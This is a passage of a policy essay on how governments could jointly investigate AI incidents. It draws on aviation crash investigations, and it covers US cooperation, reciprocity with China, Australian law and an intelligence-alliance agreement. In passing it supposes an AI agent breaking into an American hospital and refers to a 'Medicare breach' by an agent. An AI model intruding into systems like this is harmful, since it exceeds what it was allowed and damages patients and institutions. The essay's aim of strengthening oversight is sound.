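Governments don't have to wait for the final report to act. Within three days of the Ethiopian crash, regulators around the world, including the FAA, had grounded the 737 MAX. An AI developer or regulator could likewise preserve a copy of a dangerous model and switch it off at once, while investigators took longer to establish the causes. The investigators could also issue urgent recommendations before they finished. Findings about an older model may still be useful if newer models share its weakness or the company still makes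 decisions in the same way.

A shared investigation would suffer most if the developer's home government refused to cooperate. The United States could decline to join an agreement, or join and then withhold evidence on grounds of national security, and other countries couldn't force it to comply. In 1944 the United States accepted rules that let other countries lead investigations into crashes of American aircraft, even though American companies dominated aircraft manufacturing. The rules benefited it because those countries would have had the wreckage anyway, and it could now take part in investigations it might otherwise have been left out of. It has no such reason to accept foreign leadership of investigations into American AI.

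The best reason for the United States to let other countries lead investigations of American developers would be reciprocity. Chinese companies have released powerful models that anyone can download, and American companies and hospitals could suffer when such models fail. If an agent run by a Chinese developer broke into an American hospital, the United States would want to lead the investigation and see the developer's logs. China would be more likely to agree if the United States had accepted the same duty. Neither government seems close to accepting it, and each would worry that the other would hand over incomplete evidence.

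Affected states could also deal with the developer directly. Australia is still preparing its AI law, so it could require any company that sells a frontier model there to preserve evidence worldwide and cooperate with Australian-led investigations, including those into the company's internal agents. OpenAI might accept this to protect its Australian business. The US government could still block the transfer of evidence, as it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, but it would have to do so openly and over a particular incident.

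An agreement among a few countries would be easier to reach than a global one. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand already share intelligence, so they have ways to clear one another's staff and protect secrets. They could begin with incidents like the Medicare breach, in which nobody died and the agent had no military role. Other countries might reasonably see this as a group for American allies, but the agreement would at least give Australia a right to OpenAI's logs. The members would also find out whether an American administration was willing to honour that right.
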